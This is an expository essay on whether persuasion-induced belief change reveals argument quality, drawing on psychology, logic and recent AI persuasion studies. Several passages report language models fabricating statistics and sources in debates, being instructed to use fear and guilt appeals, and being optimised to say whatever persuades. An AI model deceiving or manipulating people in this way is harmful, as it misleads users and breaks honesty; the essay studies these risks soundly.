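# Whether belief change under persuasion reveals the quality of arguments

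## Belief change and argument quality: the two things being compared

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate how much they agree with a claim, read an argument or have a conversation (in recent work, often with a chatbot), and then rate their agreement again. Researchers record the size of the change and often treat a large change as a sign that the argument was good. Whether that inference is justified depends on what the change in ratings measures.

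Suppose Ruth and Owen each rate their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the claim that their city should lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Both start at 50. Ruth then reads that braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 20 needs less than half the braking distance of a car travelling at 30. She also reads that children cross these streets every day and that the lower limit would add about a minute to most trips. All of this is true of her city. Owen reads that child road deaths fell by 71 per cent in cities that made the change, a figure the writer made up. Both move to 62. The researcher records a 12-point change for each, so the data do not distinguish the two cases.

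The case is simplified but realistic. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, debate with 33 people, and in some of the debates they let it make up statistics and sources where it had no real ones. The model told one teacher that, according to a study, 62% of users believe social media moderation leads to healthier discussion. She could not tell from the sentence alone whether such a study existed. A 12-point shift is also realistic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with one version of GPT-4o moved British adults by 11.76 points on average.

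### What the numbers describe

A *belief shift* is the change in a person's stated belief or agreement from before a message to after it, or the difference in stated belief or agreement between a group that received the message and a control group. The *persuasive effect* of a message is the average belief shift it causes, for whatever reason.

The control group matters because answers drift. Someone who rates the same claim twice in ten minutes may give different numbers without reading anything in between. If readers of Ruth's leaflet start at 50 and end at an average of 62, while comparable people who saw no leaflet drift from 50 to 53, the leaflet's effect is 9 points, not 12. Hackenburg and colleagues measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that half the readers moved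 by 24 and the other half did not move.

Belief shift and persuasive effect describe what happened to readers, whereas *argument quality* is how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion, by a standard that does not depend on whom the argument persuades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* defines an *argument* as consisting of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion.

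A *cue* is a feature of a message that can sway readers without their scrutinizing its arguments. Two cues come up often in the research. *Source credibility* is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is, which may differ from the truth. *Fluency* is how easily people read and understand a text. If Owen's leaflet had carried the name of a professor of transport engineering, or if its writer had used short sentences instead of long ones, Owen's belief might have changed more, even though the leaflet gave him no new reason.

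Psychologists draw the line between arguments and cues in a different place from logicians. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes persuasion through scrutiny of arguments from persuasion through cues, and it counts as an argument any information that bears on the merits of a position as the reader sees them. Their example is a cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The riders may be an argument for a teenage smoker who cares mainly about image, but only a cue for a non-smoker over fifty. This definition suits a theory of what goes on in people's heads, but it means that a psychologist and a logician may mean different things by a "strong argument". Petty and Cacioppo remark that an experimenter can construct strong arguments even if that requires "fabricating information",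 so Owen may well have read a strong argument in their sense.

### When an argument is good

The usual informal test of a good argument comes from *Logical Self-Defense*, a 1977 textbook by the philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair. A good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient for it. A premise is acceptable if it is true or otherwise reasonable to believe, and relevant if it lends the conclusion any support. The premises are sufficient if together they support the conclusion enough to warrant accepting it, even if only as likely or plausible.

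Ruth's leaflet does fairly well. She can check the physics. The physics, the children and the extra minute all bear on whether the limit is a good idea, and together they make a respectable case, though a critic might ask how many drivers would obey the new signs. Owen's leaflet fails only on acceptability, because its statistic is invented. A 71 per cent fall in child deaths would be highly relevant and, if true, would go a long way towards sufficiency. Invented evidence like this is hard for a reader to catch because the reasoning is in order and the fault lies in a fact the reader cannot see. A bad argument therefore need not imply a foolish reader, since Owen may have responded sensibly to what he had good reason to think was a real statistic.

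"Acceptable" is easily confused with "accepted", which matters when comparing argument quality with belief change. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets in which people or programs rated arguments, and its classification of the ratings separates the two ideas. *Cogency* covers whether the premises are acceptable, meaning rationally worthy of belief, and whether they are relevant and sufficient. *Effectiveness* is the power to persuade a particular audience, and includes the speaker's credibility and the clarity of the style. Researchers in the field call both argument quality. Effectiveness has drawn particular interest, which the paper attributes partly to convenience, because users of debate sites such as Reddit's ChangeMyView already rate how persuasive they find one another's arguments. A researcher who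 trains a program on such ratings and reports that it recognises "quality" has measured something close to persuasion.

After thirty years of research, Blair argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the test's three criteria still have a place, but in much-modified roles. Romberg and colleagues add that judgements of quality are partly subjective, even where logic is concerned. Raters disagree about how much support is enough. These criticisms don't change the conclusion about the 71 per cent, because a test that is imprecise in borderline cases can still be clear about a fabricated premise.

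Formal logic offers a stricter standard. An argument is deductively *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and it is *sound* if its premises are also true. "Every residential street in the city has a limit of 20; Elm Road is a residential street in the city; so Elm Road has a limit of 20" is valid even if Elm Road's limit is not 20, because a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion.

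By this standard Ruth's argument is invalid. A person could grant every premise and deny the conclusion without contradiction, because drivers might ignore the signs or the same money might save more lives if the city spent it on crossings. Adding the premise that a city should adopt any measure that shortens braking distances and adds little travel time would make the argument valid. But few people would accept that premise as it stands, so the conclusion would still be in doubt.

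Most everyday arguments support a conclusion without proving it, often by combining reasons none of which is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder case: the bullet came from a gun the accused owned, he had promised in an e-mail to "get" the victim, and a witness says he pulled the trigger. Each piece of evidence is consistent with innocence, but together they may make guilt likely.

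Support of this kind comes in degrees, and so does quality. This is one reason a comparison with belief shift looks natural, since better support might be hoped to produce a larger shift. But the size of the shift also depends on where the reader began. Someone who already stands at 95 cannot move 12 points towards the claim, however good the argument. And where the support is modest, a careful reader should move only a little, so a very large shift may be a sign that something other than the reasons influenced the reader.

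### Belief and knowledge in Plato's *Gorgias*

The worry that speech can convince without giving good reasons is far older than the experiments. In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BCE, Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking, what his art produces. Gorgias answers that it produces persuasion, above all in law courts and assemblies. Socrates points out that arithmetic persuades too, since anyone who teaches people about numbers also convinces them. He then gets Gorgias to agree that learning something differs from believing it, since only belief can be false. But people who have learned something and people who only believe it have all been persuaded, so Socrates concludes that there are two forms of persuasion, one that produces belief without knowledge and one that produces knowledge.

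Gorgias concedes that orators use the kind of persuasion that produces belief. Plato's Socrates concludes that rhetoric is "a producer of persuasion for belief, not for instruction". He adds a practical reason, that nobody could teach a crowd about such weighty matters in a short time. Gorgias seems untroubled, and boasts that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when his brother could not.

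If the doctor was competent, Gorgias persuaded those patients of a true belief and probably left them in better health. But we can't tell from the dialogue whether he gave them a good reason, so the quality of his argument remains unknown.

Plato's distinction differs somewhat from the modern one, because knowledge is a condition of the hearer, while quality is a property of the argument. A pupil can hear a flawless proof, fail to follow it, and come to believe the theorem only because the teacher seems sure of it.

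### Three questions in one number

A single score cannot show how the pupil, Ruth and Owen differ, because it combines three questions: whether the message changed the belief, whether its arguments changed the belief, and whether those arguments were good.

An ordinary randomised experiment measures how much a message changes people's beliefs. Researchers randomly assign people to read the message or not, compare the two groups' average beliefs, and attribute the difference to the message as a whole, including its length, its tone and the name at the top.

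To find out whether the arguments changed people's beliefs, researchers have to vary the arguments and hold everything else as steady as they can. *Just the Facts* (2026) did this with chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, its effect on belief was about 7 points smaller. Many comparisons are less controlled. In the study by Timm and colleagues, debates that combined invented statistics with personal tailoring shifted opinion in the intended direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a short text by a human writer. The debates were also live exchanges, so the gap does not measure how much the statistics contributed.

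Measuring readers cannot by itself show whether an argument was good. Someone has to examine its premises and inference. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) illustrates this with AI agents rather than people. The agents saw panels of figures about events they had no way of knowing about. Compared with a sparse panel, a panel of true figures raised the rate at which agents committed themselves by 13.16 percentage points. A panel of entirely invented figures, which provided no evidence, raised it nearly as much, by 12.33 points.

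Separating the questions also guards against the opposite mistake, inferring how much a text changes beliefs from how it reads. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told one version of a model to use manipulative devices such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version the same goal without that instruction. In conversations about public policy, the devices appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly concludes that predicting how far a person's belief will move is a different task from detecting manipulation in the text.

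### Three views, and why the question became pressing

On one view, people who think carefully about a message are persuaded by good arguments but not bad ones, so their belief change is a fair guide to argument quality. On a rival view, an argument's quality must be judged by a separate standard, independent of whether it persuades anyone. On a third, the source and wording of a message can be evidence about whether its claim is true, so a reader who responds to them may be reasoning well.

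Whether belief change reveals the quality of arguments was long a concern mainly of philosophers and social psychologists. It became a practical question when developers and safety researchers began to score language models on how far they shift opinions, and had to decide what a high score meant. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant opinion shift as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% for six models. A model could achieve such a rate through either good explanations or effective deception. Akbulut and colleagues more cautiously named their measure persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy, because a change of belief may reflect both persuasive and manipulative cues.

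Developers can also optimise a model for the score. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, and then used it to pick the reply most likely to persuade from a dozen or more candidates. A developer who does this will get a model that argues better if belief change tracks the quality of arguments, and otherwise one that says whatever persuades people, even if it is false. The false 71 per cent figure changed Owen's belief exactly as much as the truth changed Ruth's.

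## The view that careful readers are moved by good arguments

Many bad arguments have faults that a reader can find by reading closely, though the fault in Owen's leaflet was not one of them. If the leaflet had argued for the lower limit by saying that the writer's cousin drives slowly and has a good job, Owen would have seen after a moment's thought that the cousin's career has little to do with what the limit should be. The first of the three views relies on readers scrutinizing arguments in this way. Nobody reads everything this closely, so the view needs an account of when people do.

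The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model from the late 1970s, when findings in persuasion research were inconsistent. Attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of an expert's name, or of a good argument, depends on how much the audience is thinking.

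### Motivation, ability and the two routes

The model assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes, by whatever standard of correctness they use, but cannot examine every message. Motivation and ability determine how much thought a person gives to the arguments in a message, which the model calls *elaboration*. People are more motivated when the issue affects them, when they bear responsibility for the judgement, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They are more able when they know something about the subject, when the text is clear, and when nothing distracts them. Thorough elaboration requires both motivation and ability. A juror who badly wants to reach the right verdict but cannot follow the technical testimony may have to rely on the witness's credentials.

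*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* describes a treasury secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen reworks his own taxes under the new rules, consults a tax attorney and lists the advantages and disadvantages for himself and the country. Another supports the plan because he trusts the secretary. The first has changed his mind by the *central route*, through scrutiny of the arguments, and the second by the *peripheral route*, through a cue. According to a National Cancer Institute presentation on the model (2020), the first citizen's task is to ask whether each piece of information is important, relevant and valid for assessing the merits. These criteria are fairly close to the logicians' test of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

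The two routes are the ends of a continuum. As elaboration rises, arguments matter more and cues matter less. Most readers of most messages are somewhere in the middle, where arguments and cues both have some influence.

A person can think hard without taking the central route. A student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam may work hard at guessing, reasoning that "a" is seldom correct or that "c" has come up twice already, without thinking about the subject of the question. Similarly, a listener may infer that a speaker who argues against his own interests is probably honest. Petty and Cacioppo count this as peripheral because the listener has not weighed what the speaker said. On a rival theory, however, all such inferences belong to a single process of reasoning from evidence.

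One feature of a message or its setting can also play several roles. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online overview, describes a study of pen advertisements in which the researchers put some participants in a good mood. Those who thought little liked the pen because they felt good, so their mood acted as a cue. Those who thought hard had more favourable thoughts about the pen, so their mood biased their scrutiny. A mood can even be an argument, for instance when someone is deciding whether a comedy is worth seeing. Finally, a feature can change how much people think. In an earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, rhetorical questions made people think more about a message they would otherwise have half ignored, but disrupted the thinking of people who were already paying attention.

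The claim that careful readers respond to the quality of arguments depends most on whether those readers are biased. A couple comparing mortgages for their first home want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it. Parents wondering whether their children are delinquents would much prefer one answer. Both may think at length, but the couple are more likely to see the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones. The view is therefore strongest for readers who think a good deal and have little stake in which answer is right. Petty and Cacioppo say only that even these readers are seeking the truth, which they may not find.

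### What the standard experiment compares

Researchers cannot watch people weigh arguments, so they infer that people do so from a pattern in the results. They write two messages for the same conclusion. A message is *strong* if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and *weak* if they have mostly unfavourable ones. Critics call this definition circular. The researchers then give each message to some people who have a reason to care about the issue and to others who do not.

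Suppose that people who have read nothing rate their agreement at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model predicts a pattern like this one, in which the numbers are made up:

| | Strong message | Weak message | Average | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 66 | 44 | 55 | 22 |
| Low involvement | 57 | 53 | 55 | 4 |

The average belief shift is 5 points in both rows, so it doesn't show any difference in how the two groups read. In the last column, the gap between strong and weak messages is 18 points larger for the involved readers. This difference between differences, which statisticians call an *interaction*, is the evidence for scrutiny.

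The comparison needs to include the weak message as well as the strong one. After the strong message, involved readers end at 66 and uninvolved ones at 57, but this may be because people who care about an issue become keener on any proposal about it. If so, the weak message would also have done better with involved readers. In the table it does worse with them, and even leaves them less favourable than people who read nothing. A cue such as a famous name would tend to raise the ratings for both messages and leave the gap between them unchanged. To respond differently to the two messages, readers must have taken in something that differs between them, and if the messages match in topic, length and difficulty, that is mainly the content of the arguments.

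Another way to test this view is to distract people while they hear a message. If people persuade themselves through their own thoughts, a moderate distraction should make a strong message less persuasive by interrupting favourable thoughts, and a weak one more persuasive by interrupting objections. Simply Psychology reports both effects, citing experiments from the 1960s and 1970s. The second effect is hard to explain unless undistracted people had been finding fault with the weak message.

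The psychologist Shelly Chaiken (1980) came close to this design in an experiment that gave people either two or six arguments from a likeable or a dislikeable speaker. The number of arguments swayed people who were involved in the issue, while the speaker swayed those who weren't. But someone can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them, so the number may have been a cue. The next experiment kept the number of arguments fixed and varied their quality.

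### The senior comprehensive exam

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested 145 University of Missouri undergraduates, who took part for extra course credit. The students read that the new chancellor was seeking ideas for policy changes and that the psychology department was helping by having recorded statements rated for broadcast quality. Each student then listened over headphones to a man arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate.

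The researchers varied three things, which made eight conditions of about 18 students each. To vary involvement, they told half the students that the changes would take effect the following year and the other half that this would happen in ten years, long after the students had left. To vary the source's expertise, they attributed the statement either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor of education. All the students heard the same voice on the tape.

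Finally, they varied the arguments. Each version of the message had eight, and people in a pretest rated the two versions equally easy to follow. The strong version relied on statistics and other data. One argument, as the paper summarises it, was that exams at other universities had "led to a reversal in the declining scores on standardized achievement tests". The weak version relied more on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the message's author who had taken a comprehensive exam and "now had a prestigious academic position".

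Afterwards the students rated the exams on four scales, such as good to bad, and said how far they agreed with the proposal. The researchers combined the answers into a standardised score, on which zero is the overall average and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18. The other averages were:

| | Expert, strong arguments | Expert, weak arguments | Non-expert, strong arguments | Non-expert, weak arguments |
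|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points, whichever source they came from. Among the others, the gap was about 0.3. The expert's advantage over the other source was about 0.1 among the involved students and 0.7 among the uninvolved. Both interactions were statistically significant, though the one for expertise only barely. Nearly all of these differences disappear when the four conditions are averaged within each group. Compared with students who heard no message, the average shift was 0.25 for the involved students and 0.15 for the uninvolved.

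Only the two conditions in which involved students heard strong arguments, out of eight, differed significantly from the no-message group. Attributing those arguments to a national commission instead of a high-school class made the students just 0.03 more favourable. Involved students who heard weak arguments were slightly less favourable than students who heard no message, even when the arguments came from the commission, but that difference was not significant. This result supports the first view about as well as any could, since the only clear persuasion occurred where people had both a reason to think and arguments worth accepting.

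The expertise manipulation was fairly weak, however. On an 11-point scale, students rated the expert's qualifications at 6.8 and the non-expert's at 5.7. The arguments made a larger difference to the same rating, which was 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. A more impressive source might have swayed the involved students too. But the same manipulation did influence the uninvolved students, so its weakness cannot explain the whole pattern.

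Memory does not explain the results either. Students recalled an average of 4.2 strong arguments and 3.2 weak ones, but among students given the same version, those who recalled more did not agree more. Petty and colleagues concluded that agreement depended on how students evaluated the arguments. The study had few students per condition, so replications and meta-analyses are a better guide to the size of the effect.

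Students could also find the faults in the weak message just by thinking about it. Anyone can see that one friend's career is little evidence about whether a university should introduce an exam. But no student in a cubicle could check whether achievement scores had really risen elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports the view for arguments whose premises are irrelevant or insufficient, but leaves open whether careful readers would do any better than Owen when a premise is false.

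### Attitudes that last

The model also predicts that an attitude changed by the central route will last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and guide behaviour more than one changed equally by the peripheral route. This prediction came before the rest of the theory. Petty and Cacioppo began by asking why some attitude changes persist and others fade, and they interpreted earlier studies as showing that changes tended to persist when they followed careful thought.

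Their explanation is that someone who weighs eight arguments repeatedly draws on what she already knows about the subject and connects the new information to it. Someone who defers to the Carnegie Commission may draw on her own knowledge only once. The first person has more reasons at hand when a researcher later asks for her opinion or a friend attacks it. She may also remember having thought the matter through, which makes her more confident in her conclusion and more willing to act on it.

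Whether a change in belief lasts and withstands opposing arguments seems to indicate whether reasons produced it, which a single rating cannot show. Suppose two voters move from 50 to 62 on a ballot measure, one after working through its costs and the other because a senator she likes endorsed it. A month later, or after each has read a leaflet from the other side, the first should still be near 62, while the second may have slipped back towards 50. A researcher could tell them apart without judging the arguments.

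But the prediction concerns the amount of thought, and people can think a great deal about a bad argument. If Owen compares the 71 per cent with everything he knows about traffic and finds that it fits, his new attitude should last as long as Ruth's. The anxious parents who think their way to a comforting conclusion should also hold on to it firmly. An attitude that began with a superficial cue can last too. Advertisers and campaigns can keep it alive by repeating the cue, and a voter who chose a candidate for a superficial reason may later pay more attention to the issues and form a considered opinion. A lasting change is thus some evidence that the person thought, and weaker evidence that the reasons were good. The 1981 experiment did not test whether attitudes last, because it measured them only once, right after the message.

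### Why listeners should be hard to fool

The elaboration likelihood model describes when people scrutinise arguments, but it gives less reason to expect them to be good at it. Hugo Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), offers an evolutionary reason to think they are.

Mercier, a cognitive scientist, starts from the fact that people gain a great deal from what others tell them but also risk being misled. If they accepted only what they could take on trust, they would miss much that is true and useful. Arguments can convince them when trust is not enough. For example, Sarah may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take subway line B instead of line A, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. To benefit from arguments, listeners must accept good ones and reject poor ones, which would leave them worse off. Mercier therefore expects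 people to be demanding judges of other people's arguments, but objective enough to accept a strong argument they do not like.

He does not expect this when people produce their own arguments. A speaker wants to convince, so it makes sense to look only for reasons that support their own side. It also saves effort to start with a mediocre reason and improve it if someone objects. On this account, the familiar evidence that people reason badly comes mostly from people reasoning alone, when nobody challenges the arguments they produce.

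Some of the evidence that people judge arguments well comes from children. In one experiment that Mercier cites, three-year-olds tended to believe a character who said he had seen which way a dog went over one who gave the circular reason that it went that way because it went in that direction. Adults discount an appeal to authority when the authority is not an expert or has a conflict of interest. In a wider review, Mercier (2017) concludes that propaganda, advertising and religious proselytising are generally much less effective at changing minds than people suppose. This would be true if the public were vigilant, but also if it were hard to move by any means, so it is better evidence that people resist bad arguments than that they accept good ones.

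An argument reduces how much Sarah needs to trust Martin, but she still takes his word that line A was closed, and a liar could exploit that remaining trust. In his review of gullibility, Mercier also considers the objection that defences that evolved for conversation may fail against newer challenges, such as clever marketing.

His theory also explains why a good argument may not change someone's belief. If Martin says that an apartment in Brooklyn would shorten his commute, Sarah may agree that this counts in its favour and still prefer the one in Soho, because the point is too small to outweigh her other reasons. If he is not there to answer, she may think of further objections and become surer of Soho than before. In Mercier's view, she judged the argument fairly and then produced one-sided arguments of her own, so her rating would reflect only the combined result.

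### Problems with a right answer

Logic and arithmetic problems allow a cleaner test, because researchers know which arguments are sound before anyone reads them. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, since a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

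People solve such problems much better in groups than alone, and often one member who has the right answer persuades the others. That member may have the better argument or may just be more confident. An earlier study of pairs working on easy mathematical problems shows that confidence can prevail. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), first tested arguments without signs of confidence such as tone of voice or phrases like "it's obvious". They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones, and after each answer showed them a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students switched in 18 of 40 cases when they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none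 of 35 when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

A second experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading this argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 who had understood the problem at the start gave up their answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to switch as people who had been unsure.

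A control experiment by Trouche and colleagues largely answers the objection that people who have worked out a proof are bound to be hard to shift, so that the zeros reveal more about them than about the bad arguments. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and presented the same arguments as before. The intuitive answer was now right, and people needed no special insight to hold it. The argument that had converted 42 per cent of those with the wrong answer to the original question converted 1 of 26 people. Its wording had not changed, so the difference must have come from whether the reasoning fitted the question.

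In a study of live discussion, where confident people can sway a group, the better argument still prevailed. Students at the University of Neuchâtel worked on the same puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22 to 63 per cent. In all 11 groups where someone had solved the puzzle alone, the group adopted that person's answer. In five of these groups, a single student persuaded companions who all agreed on a different answer, and in four, the most confident member had got it wrong. Many students also went on to solve new problems with the same structure, which they could hardly have done if they had merely deferred to someone.

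Ten-year-olds behaved similarly on two arithmetic problems, where the correct answer won in 14 of the 15 groups that had it. On a third problem it won in only 8 of 13, and confidence seemed to matter more. In that problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children said €10, perhaps because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like losing the first profit. The researchers suspect that children who had the right answer could add up the transactions but could not explain why €10 was wrong.

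Good arguments can prevail reliably, but only when those with the right answer can demonstrate it, the others know enough to recognise the demonstration, and people can argue with one another. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

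Some questions, such as whether a city should lower its speed limit, have no answer that anyone can demonstrate in a few lines. The evidence on these questions is more mixed but points the same way. Mercier reports that discussion also tends to improve economic and political forecasts, medical diagnoses and the detection of lies. In studies of citizens deliberating about policy, better arguments generally changed opinions more, although in some cases repeating an argument seemed to matter more than its quality.

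## The view that quality needs a standard independent of persuasion

Trouche and colleagues knew which of their arguments were sound because they could solve the puzzles themselves. Researchers who use the elaboration likelihood model usually have no such check. They call a message strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest. Critics object that this procedure cannot establish that an argument is good, and that nobody can tell whether persuasion reflects quality without first determining by other means which arguments are good.

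### The charge of circularity

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe made this objection in a 1990 textbook passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002). To report that strong arguments persuade careful readers better than weak ones, he wrote, is rather like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". He also asked what would happen if careful readers responded to both messages alike. The researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong messages, or that the readers had not been thinking after all, rather than that the theory was wrong. The textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory* reports a related charge by Paul Mongeau and James Stiff that nobody can adequately test the theory's claims about strong and weak arguments.

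The psychologist Ulrike Hahn, in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (2020), adds that a pretest shows only that one group of people found certain arguments strong, not that the group was right to. Suppose researchers pretested messages at an astrology convention. Attendees might well rate a warning not to sign a lease this month because of Mercury's position as strong. The warning would then persuade careful readers with the same beliefs, as the theory predicts.

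Petty and Cacioppo wrote in 1986 that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious", a passage O'Keefe quotes in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995). They wanted to know when people think about messages, so they needed two messages to which thinking people would respond differently, whatever the reason. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* (2003), calls argument quality in this research an "expedient methodological tool". Petty and Cacioppo also doubted that any absolute standard was available. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* they follow the psychologist Leon Festinger in holding that attitudes can be correct only relative to some standard, and that people's standards differ.

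This reply is a good defence of what the experiments show about thinking. The definition of a strong message concerns only people who think about the message, so it leaves open how everyone else will respond. In the 1981 experiment, the students who would never have to take the exam could have distinguished the two messages as sharply as the students who might, but the gap between the messages was about 0.3 points for the first group and 1.1 for the second. The definition also doesn't imply that an expert's name should matter less to people with a stake in the issue.

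But the reply does not help anyone who wants to infer quality from belief change. If "strong" means only that people respond favorably to a message when they think about it, the involved students' preference for the strong message is no evidence that they could tell good arguments from bad ones.

When O'Keefe examined the messages, he found that the strong ones did make better arguments. For example, their evidence was more relevant to the conclusion, and the benefits they promised were more desirable. He thinks these merits are the most plausible explanation for why the messages persuaded, but the experiments could not confirm this because the messages differed in several ways at once. Careful readers may also notice some faults and miss others. Even people who think hard tend to give a single example too much weight compared with statistics that summarise many.

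O'Keefe therefore asked for an account of quality that is independent of how readers respond. Researchers could then write messages whose quality they already knew and test how readers respond to them. Someone can hold this view and still count persuasiveness as one way to evaluate arguments. The philosopher Harvey Siegel (2023), for instance, accepts that people can legitimately evaluate arguments along several dimensions, but gives conceptual priority to epistemic norms, which concern whether the reasons justify belief in the conclusion.

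### Probable consequences and desirable ones

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, looked more closely at how the exam messages differed. Each argument for the exam claims that it would have some consequence. *Argument strength* is how likely people think the exam is to have that consequence, and *argument valence* is how desirable they find the consequence. If a teacher tells a student that studying harder will raise her grades, strength is how likely she thinks that is, and valence is how much she wants better grades. "Strength" here is narrower than in "strong message", where it covers anything that prompts favourable thoughts.

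When Areni and Lutz had people judge the original messages on both dimensions, the strong and weak versions differed in valence but not in strength. The strong arguments cited consequences such as higher starting salaries. The weak ones, though also in favour, cited more support from parents and more anxiety among students. People did not judge the consequences in the strong version to be more probable, even though it included statistics. Areni and Lutz suggest that this may be because judging probability and logical coherence takes more effort than judging whether a consequence is pleasant.

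Valence is more than a cue, however. A case for a policy usually needs two premises, that the policy would have a certain effect and that the effect is desirable. A student who opposes the exam because it would make people anxious has a good reason. But the value of a promised benefit also depends on its probability. A 90 per cent chance of an extra $1,000 in salary is worth $900 on average, while a 10 per cent chance of the same raise is worth $100. Someone who attends only to the size of the raise will treat these offers as equal, and a persuader could win him over just by promising a bigger raise.

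The weak arguments in other experiments are also mixed. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* reports that some referred to less favourable consequences than those in the strong version, while others referred to consequences that were irrelevant to the participants. Readers who preferred the strong message may therefore have spotted bad reasoning in the weak one, or they may just have wanted the larger benefit.

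### Argument schemes and critical questions

One way to judge arguments without measuring their effect on readers is to use *schemes*, the limited number of patterns that everyday arguments follow. Argumentation scholars have catalogued more than 60 schemes, each with critical questions about the points where arguments of that type tend to fail.

According to one of the strong arguments for the exam, a five-year study found that undergraduates' grade point average rose by 31 per cent after Duke University introduced a comprehensive exam, but by only 8 per cent at comparable schools without one. The argument is that the exam made students work harder and professors teach better, and that other universities could probably expect the same benefits.

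*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* analyses the argument for the exam using argument schemes by the Dutch scholars Schellens and Verhoeven. Overall, it is an argument from advantage: the exam raises grades, higher grades are desirable, so the exam is desirable. A critic can ask whether higher grades really are desirable, since a 31 per cent rise would be less welcome if professors had just started grading more generously.

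Within this argument is another, which infers a cause from its effect. Harder work and better teaching tend to raise grades; grades rose; so students probably worked harder and professors probably taught better. The scheme's critical questions, with the answers that two judges gave, are these:

- Is there reason to doubt that grades rose? No.
- Are harder work and better teaching necessary for such a rise? No.
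- Are there other plausible explanations? Yes. Students may have stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects, for example.

A critic could add that Duke may have changed its admissions policy in the same years. The comparison with other schools helps to rule out explanations that apply everywhere, such as a national rise in grades, but not changes at Duke alone. So the argument is respectable but has a gap, which a critic can point out without knowing whether the argument has persuaded anyone. The judges asked such questions about all eighteen exam arguments, and the strong ones did better on the whole.

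The answer about whether grades rose is based on the message's own claim. Readers found no reason in the text to doubt the 31 per cent, just as Owen had no reason to doubt the 71 per cent in his leaflet. People can use a critical question to identify what needs checking, but someone still has to check it.

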